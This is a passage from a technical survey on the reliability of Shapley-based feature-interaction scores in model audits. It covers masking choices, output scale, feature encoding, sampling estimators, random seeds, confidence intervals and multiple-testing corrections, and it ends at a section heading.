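Conditional masking can produce an interaction in a model that has none. Suppose f = x1 + x2, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the applicant has the value 1 on each. Under baseline or marginal masking, the pair scores 0. Under conditional masking, x1 = 1 implies an expected x2 of 0.5, so v is 1.5 when only x1 is present. It is also 1.5 when only x2 is present, 2 when both are, and 0 when neither is. The pair therefore scores 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = −1. The score is negative because each feature partly predicts the other in the data.

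The same thing happens with a feature the model ignores. If f = x1, conditional masking still gives v = 0.5 when only x2 is present, so the pair scores 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 0 = −0.5.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the single-feature version of this effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, yet conditional Shapley values gave it some importance because it correlates with the inputs, while marginal Shapley values gave it none.

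They argue that the right choice depends on whether the goal is to explain the model, which calls for marginal values, or the data, which calls for conditional ones. In a second experiment, they ranked each loan applicant's features by Shapley value and set them to their averages one by one in that order. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking placed some features with little effect on the model near the top. In a third experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and the conditional ranking recovered more of those 40 genes.

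An auditor may need both marginal and conditional scores. Marginal scores test whether the model responds to the gender column. Conditional scores also pick up gender information that reaches the model through other columns, so they can reveal reliance on a proxy even if the developer removed the gender column. But a nonzero conditional score for gender and occupation could come from the model combining the two, from their correlation in the data, or both.

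Conditional scores are also harder to compute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is usually unknown, so the analyst has to approximate it across the coalitions. With many columns, few or no people in the data will match an applicant exactly on a large coalition. The analyst then needs another model to estimate the distribution, and that model's errors become part of the scores.

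### Off-manifold inputs

Baseline and marginal masking avoid that estimation problem, but they can combine values that may not belong together, such as an age of 20 and 30 years of employment. Such inputs are off-manifold, meaning they do not resemble real data. The model was not trained on them, so its output may be arbitrary. An audited party can also manipulate the model's output on them to hide a sensitive feature.

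In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested how much off-manifold inputs affect Shapley values when the correct explanation is known. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In normal points, all the features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A detector separated the two groups perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest Shapley values to the first five features.

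With marginal masking, about a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level, and two-thirds failed at the highest. Conditional masking had a far lower error rate, although it used the true distribution rather than an estimate. Marginal masking caused the failures because it combined features from different points, which broke the correlations among them. The detector looks for broken correlations, so the calculation kept creating new outliers.

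A defender of marginal masking could say that the detector really does behave this way, and that an explanation of the model should include its behaviour on strange inputs. Frye and colleagues reply that running a complex model outside its domain is not a controlled test of which features it uses. Their reply is convincing for neural networks, whose behaviour far from the training data is hard to predict. It matters less for a linear model, where marginal masking recovers the coefficients. These results are for single features, but pair scores have the same problem.

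Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight ways of representing an absent feature on five datasets, again for single features. Two marginal versions agreed with each other, but the zero baseline did not agree with methods based on background data. They also trained networks to predict each kind of Shapley value. The networks identified the top feature in 90% of cases for the zero baseline, 80% for marginal masking and 63% for conditional masking.

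In 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, none of the eight versions reliably made decisions more accurate, but conditional explanations raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58% compared with no explanation. A user's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the analyst chose a suitable way to mask features.

### Output scale

Suppose two features each add 2 to the log-odds of default, regardless of the other's value, so they have no interaction on that scale. The table shows what happens on other scales. In the last column, v is 1 if the lender rejects the applicant, which it does when the probability of default exceeds 0.3.

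| Starting log-odds | Probability with neither, one, both | Pair score: log-odds | Pair score: probability | Pair score: rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.50 | 0 | +0.28 | +1 |
| −2 | 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.50, 0.88, 0.98 | 0 | −0.28 | 0 |

In the first row, the pair's score on the probability scale is 0.50 − 0.12 − 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.28. The same change in log-odds moves a probability more near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. If the applicant starts at low risk, the first feature moves the probability towards the steep part of the curve, so the second has a larger effect. If the applicant starts at 0.5, the first feature covers most of the distance to 1, so the second has a smaller effect. The starting point is the output for the fully masked input, so an analyst who reports probabilities can turn synergy into redundancy by choosing a riskier baseline.

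Changing the output scale can also remove or reverse an interaction. If the probabilities are 0.1 with neither feature, 0.3 with either alone and 0.5 with both, the interaction is 0 on the probability scale and −0.50 on the log-odds scale. If the log-odds are instead −4 with neither feature, −2 with either alone and −0.5 with both, the interaction is −0.5 in log-odds and +0.16 in probability.

Single-feature scores have a milder version of this problem. For a model that is linear in log-odds, *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that a feature's Shapley value on the log-odds scale depends only on that feature's own value. On the probability scale, it also depends on the other features.

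Stating that the scores are in log-odds still leaves some ambiguity when the analyst averages over background data, because averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities give different results. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) considers log-odds that are equally likely to be 0 or 4. Their average is 2, but averaging the probabilities gives 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of only 1.05. This difference can also create an interaction. For the applicant in the first row of the table, suppose each feature is present in half of the background population, independently of the other. Averaging log-odds gives the pair an interaction score of 0, whereas averaging probabilities and then converting to log-odds gives 0.15.

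Log-odds are a sensible choice for testing whether a logistic or similar model combines two features, because they don't add the curvature of the probability scale. Measuring how much the combination raised an applicant's predicted risk requires probabilities. Scores based on the decision itself are closest to what happened to the applicant, but they can jump by a whole unit when an output crosses the cutoff.

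### Bucketed ages and merged categories

Developers often group ages into ranges or merge small categories before training. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how this affects single-feature SHAP scores. They trained boosted decision trees on census data from Virginia to predict whether people earned over $50,000 (46,144 people, 8 features) and whether they had public health insurance (25,524 people, 16 features).

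In one set of experiments, the model was retrained after each change to the encoding. On the income data, age moved by up to 20 positions in the importance ranking for some people. Where age had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five positions. Keeping one racial category separate and merging the rest lowered the average score for race in every case. Some of these changes may be genuine, since a model given only broad age ranges has less information about age.

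In the other experiments, the model stayed fixed and only the data given to the explainer changed. In the scenario, a vendor controls the data and the model and wants a sensitive feature to look unimportant, while an auditor receives pre-processed data and black-box access to the model. An optimiser searched for age boundaries that lowered age in the importance ranking, and these usually lowered it more than ranges of equal width did. Merging White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero on the insurance data.

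The researchers also checked whether the scores still added up to the model's original decision. They did for 89% to 95% of people in the age attack on the income data, 94% to 97% in the age attack on the insurance data, and at least 98% in the race attacks. With only two age ranges on the income data, the scores for about one person in nine added up to a different decision. An auditor with a record of the original decisions could notice this, but one who sees only the pre-processed data might not.

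The study considered each sensitive feature separately and lists interactions between them as future work, but some consequences for pairs follow from the definitions. In the paper's illustration, Ann is 30 and the other three people in the data are 40, 50 and 40. If these four rows are the background data, the three with a different age from Ann's can contribute to an interaction between age and education. After the vendor groups everyone under 50, only the 50-year-old's row can contribute, because the others now have the same age range as Ann. The pair's score will usually shrink, though it could grow if the lost contributions had been offsetting the remaining one. If the baseline were instead one of the 40-year-olds, every interaction involving age would be exactly 0 after the grouping under all five indices.

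Encodings can also split one feature into several players. One-hot encoding, a common method, turns race into a separate yes-or-no column for each category. Masking these columns separately creates people with two races or none. Hwang, Bell and colleagues add up the columns' scores to get a total for race, but for pairwise interactions this total can differ from the score race would get as a single player. In the earlier four-player example, suppose A and B are two columns of the same feature. The SII scores of A with C and B with C add up to 2/3, but if A and B form one player, its score with C is 1/2.

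The auditor can avoid this by masking all of a feature's columns together, if the vendor discloses which columns belong to that feature. To detect the effect of bucketing or merging, the auditor also needs the raw values and the code that transformed them.

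## Sampling error and random seeds

Every interaction score has one exact value once the analyst has fixed the baseline, encodings, output scale and index. With more than about 25 players, most software has to estimate that value from a sample of coalitions. The random seed, the number that sets a program's random draws, determines which coalitions are sampled, so two runs with different seeds can give different scores for the same applicant.

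An estimator's variance is how much its scores vary between seeds. Its bias is the difference between its average score over all seeds and the exact score. Rerunning the calculation with different seeds shows the variance but not the bias.

| Method | What is random | Bias | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | Arrival orders | None | Many, because each order informs few sets |
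| SHAP-IQ, SVARM-IQ | Coalitions | None | Any number gives an estimate, but noise grows with order |
| KernelSHAP-IQ | Coalitions in the regression | Usually small, shrinks with the budget | At least one per fitted score |
| SPEX | Parts of the query design | Misses small effects | Depends mainly on the number of large effects |
| ProxySPEX | Coalitions used to fit the trees | Errors of the trees, plus discarded effects | Works with small budgets |
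| ProxySHAP | Coalitions used to fit the trees | Errors of the trees, unless corrected | Works with small budgets, but the correction needs more |

### Permutation sampling

Permutation sampling follows the random arrival order in the definition of SII. It shuffles the players and, for each adjacent pair, computes the discrete derivative given the coalition of players before the pair. The average of a pair's derivatives over many shuffles is an unbiased estimate of its SII.

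Fumagalli and colleagues call this approach very inefficient. With 20 players, one shuffle puts 19 of the 190 pairs side by side and takes 40 model runs, so each pair gets one derivative per 400 runs on average. After five shuffles, about 59% of the pairs would still have no estimate. For triples, one shuffle covers 18 of the 1,140 sets and takes 76 runs, so each triple gets one derivative per 4,800 runs on average.

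The version for STII uses the players ahead of whichever member of a pair comes first in the shuffle, so the two members don't have to be adjacent. One shuffle then covers all 190 pairs, but it takes 211 runs.

### Using every query for every score

SHAP-IQ avoids this waste by writing the index as one weighted sum of the outputs v(T) over all coalitions T. The weight of v(T) in the score of a set S depends only on the size of T and how many members S and T share. SHAP-IQ draws coalitions at random, multiplies each output by its weight, divides by the probability of drawing that coalition, and averages the results, so every query updates every score. If the budget allows, it evaluates all nearly empty and nearly full coalitions and samples only the rest.

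Fumagalli and colleagues prove that these estimates are unbiased and converge to the exact scores. The estimates for k-SII and STII also sum to the correct total at any sampling budget, but those for FSII do not. SVARM-IQ builds on the same idea but reduces the variance by dividing the coalitions into groups and estimating each group's average separately.

Sample reuse is vulnerable to a few rare coalitions with very large multipliers. Suppose there are 20 players and the program draws every coalition size with equal probability. The coalition containing only the pair of interest comes up once in 3,990 draws on average, and the program multiplies that coalition's output by 210. For a triple, the coalition containing only those three players comes up once in 23,940 draws on average and has a multiplier of 1,330. In a sample of 10,000 draws, one such draw changes the pair's score by 0.021 times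 the coalition's output, and the triple's score by 0.133 times.

Thies and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting variance. For SII and a set of s players, with s at least 2, the variance is at most proportional to

M² × n^(s − 1) / m,

where M is the largest absolute value of v and m is the query budget. For single players, log n replaces the power of n. They also give a value function whose variance grows at exactly this rate, so no general bound can grow more slowly.

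With 20 players, n^(s − 1) is 20 for pairs and 400 for triples, so the bound for triples is 20 times as large if we ignore the constants. But the constants also depend on the order and offset part of this increase. The table uses the full formula from the proof, with outputs between −1 and 1.

| Players in the set | Growth with n | Bound on variance × budget, n = 20 | Largest standard error, 10,000 queries |
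|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log n | 7.6 | 0.03 |
| 2 | n | 58 | 0.08 |
| 3 | n² | 395 | 0.20 |

Guaranteeing the same accuracy for triples as for pairs therefore takes about seven times as many queries with 20 players, and about 26 times as many with 100. These are worst cases for independent draws. SHAP-IQ evaluates all the extreme coalitions when it can, which removes the largest multipliers from the random sampling.

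An auditor interested in one pair can get a tighter bound by drawing coalitions in proportion to that pair's own weights. Thies and colleagues show that the bound then becomes M² × 4^s / m, regardless of the number of players. For a pair, the figure in the third column would be 16, compared with 58 for 20 players and 223 for 100 players under the general scheme. But because the sample is tailored to that pair, the auditor has to choose the pair before running the model.

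### Regression

KernelSHAP-IQ treats the scores as unknown coefficients and fits them to the sampled outputs by weighted regression. When a regression fits all the scores jointly, its noise comes from the part of the output that the scores cannot reproduce, not from the output's overall size. If a model has only single-feature and pair effects, a joint regression up to order 2 recovers them exactly, provided the sample contains enough different coalitions.

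Including interactions adds many coefficients to the regression. With 20 players, there are 211 coefficients up to pairs and 1,351 up to triples, including the constant. With 60 players, there are 1,831 and 36,051. If there are fewer queries than coefficients, many sets of scores fit the sample equally well, and the software needs an extra rule to choose one.

### Sparse recovery and tree proxies

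SPEX reduces the number of queries by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It writes v in terms of Fourier coefficients, which are similar to Möbius coefficients but compare outputs across all coalitions instead of building up from the empty one. It then chooses patterns of masked inputs that let it find the large coefficients without fitting every possible one. If a model has many small effects that are important together, SPEX will miss them.

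ProxySPEX also looks for a small number of effects, but it starts from a random sample of coalitions. It fits boosted decision trees that predict v(T) from the list of players present. These trees are the proxy, and analysing them takes much less computation than analysing the model. ProxySPEX extracts their Fourier coefficients and keeps the smallest set that accounts for 95% of the sum of the squared coefficients. An optional last step refits the kept coefficients to the sampled outputs.

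ProxySHAP, which Thies and colleagues introduced, also fits trees but discards nothing, because it has formulas that compute each index directly from them. It can also correct for the proxy's errors. All these indices are linear in v, so

score of v = score of the proxy + score of (v − proxy).

The formulas give the proxy's score exactly, and the program estimates the remainder, called the residual, by sample reuse. This correction makes the result exact once the sample contains all 2^n coalitions, whereas the trees' errors would otherwise remain.

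### The benchmark over 54 datasets

Thies and colleagues compared these estimators, except SPEX, on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, molecules, image-caption pairs and synthetic games. They typically explained 30 inputs per dataset. Their main error measure was the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared exact scores, so a method that reported zero for every interaction would have an error of 1.

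ProxySHAP had the lowest error in most settings, often by several orders of magnitude. It beat ProxySPEX, previously the best method for small budgets, and KernelSHAP-IQ, previously the best for large ones. KernelSHAP-IQ had lower error for pairwise interactions on some tables with 30 to 36 columns at large budgets.

The benchmark is less informative about long prompts. Every table with more than 25 columns used a tree-based model, which should be easy for a tree proxy to imitate. The researchers acknowledge this possible advantage and note that ProxySHAP also led on other kinds of model. But among the trained models that were not tree-based, only a graph network and CLIP had more than 25 players, and CLIP had no exact scores for comparison. The only text-only dataset consisted of film reviews with 14 players, and the model was DistilBERT, a small, older language model.

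On 32 tabular datasets, the residual correction reliably improved single-feature scores. For pairs, it helped with up to 90 features if the budget was large enough. For triples, it made the scores worse in games with more than about 30 features, even at large budgets. It also failed to improve the CLIP explanations and took about ten times as long to compute. The paper recommends using the correction with fewer than 30 players, or when the budget is much larger than n^(k − 1), where k is the highest order estimated.

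The variance bound explains only part of this pattern. For the Banzhaf index, the bound grows with the square root of n, which suggests that the correction should remain useful at higher player counts. But at 35,000 queries, the correction stopped helping Banzhaf pair scores at about 35 players, whereas it still helped SII pair scores at 90. ProxySHAP also uses the same coalitions to fit the proxy and estimate the residual, so the bound does not strictly apply. Using separate samples would fix this, but it made the estimates worse in the tests.

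### Stable scores that are wrong

The earlier four-player effect shows how a proxy can give nearly the same wrong answer for every seed. The output rises by 1 only when A, B, C and D are all present, and the exact SII of each pair is 1/3. If the proxy is a regression with only single-player and pair terms, and every coalition is equally likely to be sampled, its score for A and B converges to 1/4 as the sample grows. More queries therefore make the runs agree more closely, but the gap of about 0.083 from the exact score remains.

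A residual correction from a separate sample would remove this bias on average. With 20 players and 10,000 queries, the bound for sample reuse limits the correction's standard error to 0.024, so the correction is worth making. With 500 queries, the bound rises to 0.106, and the correction could add more error than it removes.

Tree proxies have their own version of this problem. If two players never appear on the same path through any tree, the pair's uncorrected score is exactly zero, so a zero may mean either that the model does not combine the two features or that the trees missed the combination. Results also depend on the proxy's settings. On tables with more than 1,000 columns, Thies and colleagues got much better results from 2,000 trees of depth 3 than from the default of 100 trees of depth 6. However, no sum of depth-3 trees can exactly represent an effect of four players.

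In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2023) traced the instability of Kernel SHAP, the regression method for single-feature scores, to the random choice of coalitions. To remedy this, they fill complete layers of coalitions. Layer 1 contains all coalitions with exactly one feature present or exactly one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on.

With 15 features and 1,200 queries, the standard program completes layers 1 and 2, which hold 240 coalitions, and draws the other 960 at random from layers 3 to 7. The modified program also completes layer 3, so it draws only 50 coalitions at random, all from layer 4. If the budget ends exactly at the end of a layer, nothing is drawn at random, so every run is identical.

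Kelodjou and colleagues then compared exact scores with those from layer 1 alone, which takes only two queries per feature. They measured agreement with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for an estimate no better than giving every feature the same score. The average R² was at least 0.94 in eight of the 15 combinations of dataset and model. But it was 0.02 for a random forest on credit card data, where they tested ten customers, and −0.07 for a support vector machine on dry bean data. The layer 1 scores were perfectly repeatable in all 15 combinations.

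Layer 1 is not enough for pairs, because it generally contains no coalition with exactly two players present. Adding layer 2 gives each pair's discrete derivative in two contexts, with all the other players masked and with all of them present. If the four-player effect occurred in a 20-column table, averaging these two derivatives would give the pair A and B a score of 0.5 on every run, while the exact SII would still be 0.33.

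### A limit on every algorithm

Better algorithms can reduce the number of queries only so far. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats an explanation as a message and the model's masked outputs as the channel that transmits it. If k of d features matter and every set of k is equally likely, identifying the right set takes log2 C(d, k) bits of information. The number of queries must be at least that many bits divided by the channel's capacity, which is the most bits one query can convey on average.

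If the explanation requires more bits per query than this, the probability of error approaches 1 as the problem grows, for any algorithm. If it requires fewer, the probability that an exhaustive search over possible sets succeeds approaches 1. The second result applies to single features in a linear model with Gaussian noise.

Finding 10 salient features among 100 takes about 44 bits. The same formula gives about 101 bits for 10 salient pairs among the 4,950 possible ones, and about 151 bits for 10 salient triples. Dividing these figures by the capacity, in bits per query, gives the minimum number of queries. If the signal's variance is 15 times that of the noise, the capacity is ½ × log2(1 + 15) = 2 bits per query, and the minimum would be 22 queries for features, 51 for pairs and 76 for triples.

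These minimums are low because the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Practical methods need more queries. In a test with 12 features, of which two mattered, exhaustive search began to succeed at close to the theoretical minimum number of queries. Lasso, a regression that favours few nonzero coefficients, needed more, and ordinary regression needed more still. But exhaustive search is impractical for large problems, since there are about 2^101 ways to choose 10 pairs from 4,950.

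Interactions can also make single-feature explanations less reliable. Karakaya and Ercetin added pairwise interactions to a noise-free linear model and used fewer queries than features. As the interactions became comparable in size to the single-feature effects, both regression methods often picked the wrong features.

The limit is less firm for a deterministic model, whose output could in principle carry many bits in its decimal places. The paper treats whatever a linear explanation fails to fit as Gaussian noise, which it notes gives a lower bound on the capacity. The true capacity may be higher, so recovery may still be possible with a budget below the calculated minimum.

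### Changing the explainer seed

Background data add another source of randomness, which can matter even if the program evaluates every coalition. In their study of explanation multiplicity, Hwang and colleagues used a dual-seed protocol to separate the explainer from the model. The explainer seed selects the background rows, and the model seed controls training. They varied one seed at a time, with five runs each, and compared every pair of runs. The results below are all for single features, with the explainer seed varied and the trained model fixed.

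Runs disagreed most on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers and ten columns, with a neural network called FT-Transformer. With 100 random background rows, the top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between runs. Compressing the training data into a more representative set of 100 rows reduced this to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, the feature with the largest average score stayed first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

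The study evaluated every coalition of these ten columns, so coalition sampling cannot explain the disagreement on this dataset. Using more background rows would reduce the disagreement, but a larger coalition budget would not. On the German Credit data, which has 16 columns, the program also had to sample coalitions, and the software's seed did not control that sampling. The effects of coalition sampling and the choice of background rows are harder to separate there.

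The choice of measure again affected the result. Hwang and colleagues compared the disagreement with what they would expect from randomly perturbed scores or rankings. Almost no comparison exceeded this reference level when they measured the straight-line distance between lists of scores. When they measured overlap of the top three features, 10% to 65% of comparisons on the Give Me Some Credit dataset exceeded it, depending on the model and on which of three sampling methods chose the background rows. This is probably because many features had similar scores, so small changes were enough to reorder them. Explanations of confident predictions were not reliably more stable than those of uncertain ones, and on this dataset they sometimes varied more.

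Replacing the background data with cluster averages made the runs agree much more closely, but often moved the scores away from those based on the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-data result by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random rows. Part of this gap arises because the clusters define a different value function, which changes the quantity being estimated.

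Pair scores have the same kind of noise. In the earlier example of f = x1 × x2, the pair's score is 1 with one background row and −1 with the other. If both rows are equally common in the full data, the exact score is 0. An estimate that uses the same 100 random rows for every coalition has a standard error of 0.1, and its sign depends on which rows are drawn. Halving the error takes 400 rows and four times as many model runs.

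Fixing the explainer's random seed makes a report repeatable but does not reduce sampling error. It also allows an audited party to try several seeds and submit the most favorable run. Results from several seeds chosen by the auditor would be harder to manipulate and could be used to compute confidence intervals.

### Models with random outputs

Language models usually generate text by sampling, so the same masked prompt can produce a different answer each time. This makes the value function random. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how this randomness affects the guarantees of single-feature Shapley values.

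Efficiency fails if the program reruns the model each time it needs a coalition's value. In the three-word game, v("hand") enters the score of "hand" with a weight of 1/3, and the scores of "green" and "new" with a weight of −1/6 each. These weights cancel if all three calculations use the same value. If the model instead gives 0 in the calculation for "hand" but 0.6 in the other two, "green" and "new" each lose 0.1, and the scores add up to 4.8 instead of 5. Interchangeable players still get equal scores, and irrelevant players still get zero, but only if the observed outputs meet the conditions for interchangeability or irrelevance exactly, which random variation makes unlikely.

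Storing the first output for each coalition and reusing it restores all three properties and reduces the number of model calls from about n × 2^n to 2^n. Naudot and colleagues warn that this may make the model look less random than it is, because the scores describe a single draw per coalition. Averaging several draws reduces the noise, but efficiency still fails if the program computes a new average each time. An analyst can avoid both problems by averaging several draws for each coalition, storing the average and reporting the variation separately.

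The noise grows with the order of the interaction. Suppose there are ten players, the program stores one output for each of the 1,024 coalitions, and each output has independent noise with standard deviation σ. The standard deviation is then 0.22σ for a Shapley value, 0.34σ for a pair's SII and 0.55σ for a triple's. Möbius coefficients are much noisier because they add and subtract individual outputs without averaging over contexts. Their standard deviations are 2σ for a pair, 2.8σ for a triple and 4σ for a group of four.

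Qin and colleagues avoid the randomness of text generation by using the probability of a specified next token. An auditor who can see only the generated text needs repeated draws. Cutting the noise in a four-word Möbius coefficient from 4σ to σ takes 16 draws for each of the 16 coalitions, or 256 model calls for one score.

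## Confidence intervals and multiple testing

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. For one model, one applicant and a fixed value function, the exact score doesn't vary, so the interval reflects only sampling error and narrows as the program evaluates more coalitions. Once the program has evaluated all of them, the score is known exactly, so the interval has zero width and no test is needed.

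### Claims about more than one prediction

A claim about a population needs a different interval, one that also accounts for variation between individuals. Suppose an auditor estimates the interaction between age and postcode for 400 applicants. The true interaction scores vary between applicants with a standard deviation of 0.20, and each estimate has an independent sampling error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The standard error of the average is then √(0.20² + 0.10²) / √400 = 0.0112. Unlimited model queries for these applicants would lower it only to 0.0100, while adding another 400 applicants would lower it to 0.0079.

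Averaging absolute scores, as SHAP reports often do, creates a further problem because errors no longer cancel. If the pair's true score were 0 for everyone, the absolute estimates would still average about 0.08, with an ordinary confidence interval from 0.074 to 0.086. Adding applicants would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. One solution is to compute two independent, unbiased estimates for each applicant and multiply them. The average of these products is an unbiased estimate of the mean squared score.

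*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) develops confidence intervals for the mean absolute and mean squared SHAP values of single features. These intervals describe how the features relate to the outcome in the population, not how any particular model uses them. A lender's model could ignore a feature that matters in the population or rely on one that doesn't.

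Claims about a training procedure must also account for variation between trained models. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) distinguishes this variation from the error from evaluating one fixed model on a finite test set. Measuring the variation requires retraining on resampled data. Because the resampled training sets overlap, ordinary confidence intervals are too narrow, and the guide describes corrected ones. These methods are for single-feature importance based on prediction error, but interaction scores from retrained models have the same overlap problem.

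### Standard errors from repeated or batched runs

The simplest way to get a standard error is to repeat the calculation with different seeds. If ten runs give a pair an average score of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.06, the standard error of the average is 0.06 / √10 = 0.019. Ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the 95% interval uses a multiplier of 2.26 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives a range of 0.26 to 0.34.

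In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) get a standard error from a single run. Their program computes an independent estimate from each of several small batches of samples, and uses all the samples for the final estimate. Because the variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, they can calculate the standard error of the final estimate from the spread between batches. If the estimates from 20 batches of 500 queries have a standard deviation of 0.09, the standard error for all 10,000 queries is about 0.09 × √(500 / 10,000) = 0.020.

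This method was developed for single features. In a regression that includes interactions, each batch must also be large enough to fit all the coefficients. With 20 players, a batch of 500 queries is enough for pairs but not for triples.

The software package *shapr* (2025) samples coalitions until an applicant's largest standard error is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between that applicant's highest and lowest scores. It estimates the standard errors by bootstrapping, which means resampling the coalitions it has already drawn. When it explains many applicants, it applies this rule to the median applicant, so almost half of them may still have errors above this limit.

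All these methods measure only what varies between runs or batches. If every run uses the same 100 background rows, the standard error leaves out the error from choosing those rows. Rare coalitions with large multipliers can also make the spread misleading. If there are 20 players and SHAP-IQ's estimator draws all coalition sizes equally often, only about one batch in eight would contain the coalition of just the pair of interest. The estimates from the other batches could be close to each other and still miss that coalition's contribution.

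Proxy bias doesn't show up in the spread either. With a standard error of 0.01, the regression proxy from the earlier four-player example would have a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.27, which excludes the exact SII of 0.33. Tree proxies can be even more misleading, because a pair the trees miss in every run gets a score of 0 with a standard error of 0. The residual correction Thies and colleagues use generally gives every set a nonzero score, so the sampling noise becomes visible again.

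For one disputed pair, the auditor can avoid this bias by replacing the proxy with the tailored sampling described earlier.

### Testing 1,330 scores at once

A significance test starts from a null hypothesis, for example, that a pair's true interaction score is zero. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. With 20 features, there are 1,330 pairs and triples to test. If all their true scores were zero, testing each one at the 5% level would produce about 66 false findings.

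The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the 1,330 tests, so each p-value must be below about 0.00004. This limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of making at least one false finding, to 5%. To count as significant, an estimate must be about 4.1 standard errors from zero, up from 1.96. The analyst needs about three times as many queries to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same effect. With only ten repeated runs, the threshold is about 7.5 standard errors because the standard error is so uncertain.

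The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls it by sorting the p-values and finding the largest k for which the kth smallest is at most 0.05 × k / 1,330. It then reports the k sets with the smallest p-values. If it reports 20, about one of them may be false.

| Rule at the 5% level, 1,330 tests | Threshold, in standard errors | What it limits |
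|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.96 | Error rate of each test separately |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 20 findings | 3.4 | Expected share of false findings |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli, 20 findings | 3.9 | The same, however the tests depend on each other |
| Bonferroni | 4.1 | Probability of any false finding |

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure assumes that the p-values are independent or positively dependent. Interaction scores may violate this, because the same queries enter many scores with different signs. Controlling the false discovery rate suits an auditor who is screening for pairs to investigate further. An accusation that a lender combines two particular features calls for family-wise control, because that accusation can be false even when most of the other findings are correct.

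Testing every possible group of features greatly increases the number of tests. Sugiyama and Borgwardt (2017), in *Finding Statistically Significant Interactions between Continuous Features*, call Bonferroni too conservative for this many tests, since 30 features form more than a billion combinations. They use Tarone's method, which corrects only for combinations whose p-value could fall below the threshold. Their tests look for associations between features and labels in data, so they don't apply directly to explanation scores. A simpler way for an auditor to reduce the number of tests is to fix the highest interaction order in advance. With 190 pairs and no triples, the Bonferroni threshold is 3.65 standard errors.

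Multiple-testing corrections also depend on valid p-values. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations with 30 features, ten of which affected the outcome. With permutation p-values, neither Benjamini–Hochberg nor Benjamini–Yekutieli kept the false discovery rate to the 20% target.

Their alternative, Diamond, adds a decoy copy of each feature that has the same correlations but carries no extra information about the outcome. It trains a model on the real and decoy features, then uses the scores of pairs containing decoys to estimate how many high-scoring real pairs are false. For tree-based models, it starts from Shapley-based pair scores. Pairs of individually important features tended to score highly even without interacting, so Diamond first removes the part of each pair's score that the single-feature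 scores predict. With this correction, it met the 20% target, though it tends to be conservative and handles only pairs. Diamond explains a newly trained model with twice as many inputs, which limits its use for auditing an existing one.

### The choice of null hypothesis

Most pairs of inputs to a neural network probably have at least a tiny interaction, so testing whether a score differs from zero is often uninformative. With enough queries, even a score of 0.001 becomes statistically significant. Testing whether the score exceeds a threshold set in advance, such as the one for salient interactions, keeps trivial effects out of the findings.

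Definitions of "no interaction" also vary. *Beyond Interaction Scores* (2026), which selects interactions by independent replication, uses a definition based on F(a, b), the model's average prediction when two features are set to a and b and the others keep their distribution in the data. The pair has no interaction if F(a, b) = c + α(a) + β(b), meaning the effect of one feature on F does not depend on the value of the other.

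A pair can meet this condition and still have a large Shapley interaction score. Suppose the model is x1 × x2 × x3 and the features are independent with mean 0. The average prediction is 0 for any fixed values of x1 and x2, because x3 averages to 0. But for an applicant whose three features all equal 1, marginal masking gives the pair x1 and x2 an SII of 1/2. A test of the first definition therefore cannot rule out an interaction in an individual decision.

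### Choosing the largest scores

Reports usually show only the highest-scoring sets, and ordinary intervals around those scores are misleading. Suppose the true scores of all 190 pairs are zero, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 0.05. The largest estimate will typically be about 2.9 standard errors, or 0.145, from zero. If it is positive, its ordinary 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.24 and excludes the true value of zero. Estimates of real interactions are affected too, because a pair is more likely to reach the top of the list in a run that overestimates it.

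The auditor can use half the queries to choose five sets and the other half to estimate their scores. Correcting for only five tests gives a threshold of 2.58 standard errors in the second half. Splitting the queries makes each standard error √2 times as large, so this threshold is equivalent to 3.6 standard errors from the full sample. That is below the 4.1 needed to test all 1,330 sets, but a real interaction is tested only if it ranks in the top five in the first half. The auditor can also tailor the second half of the queries to the chosen sets.

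### Verifying a ranking

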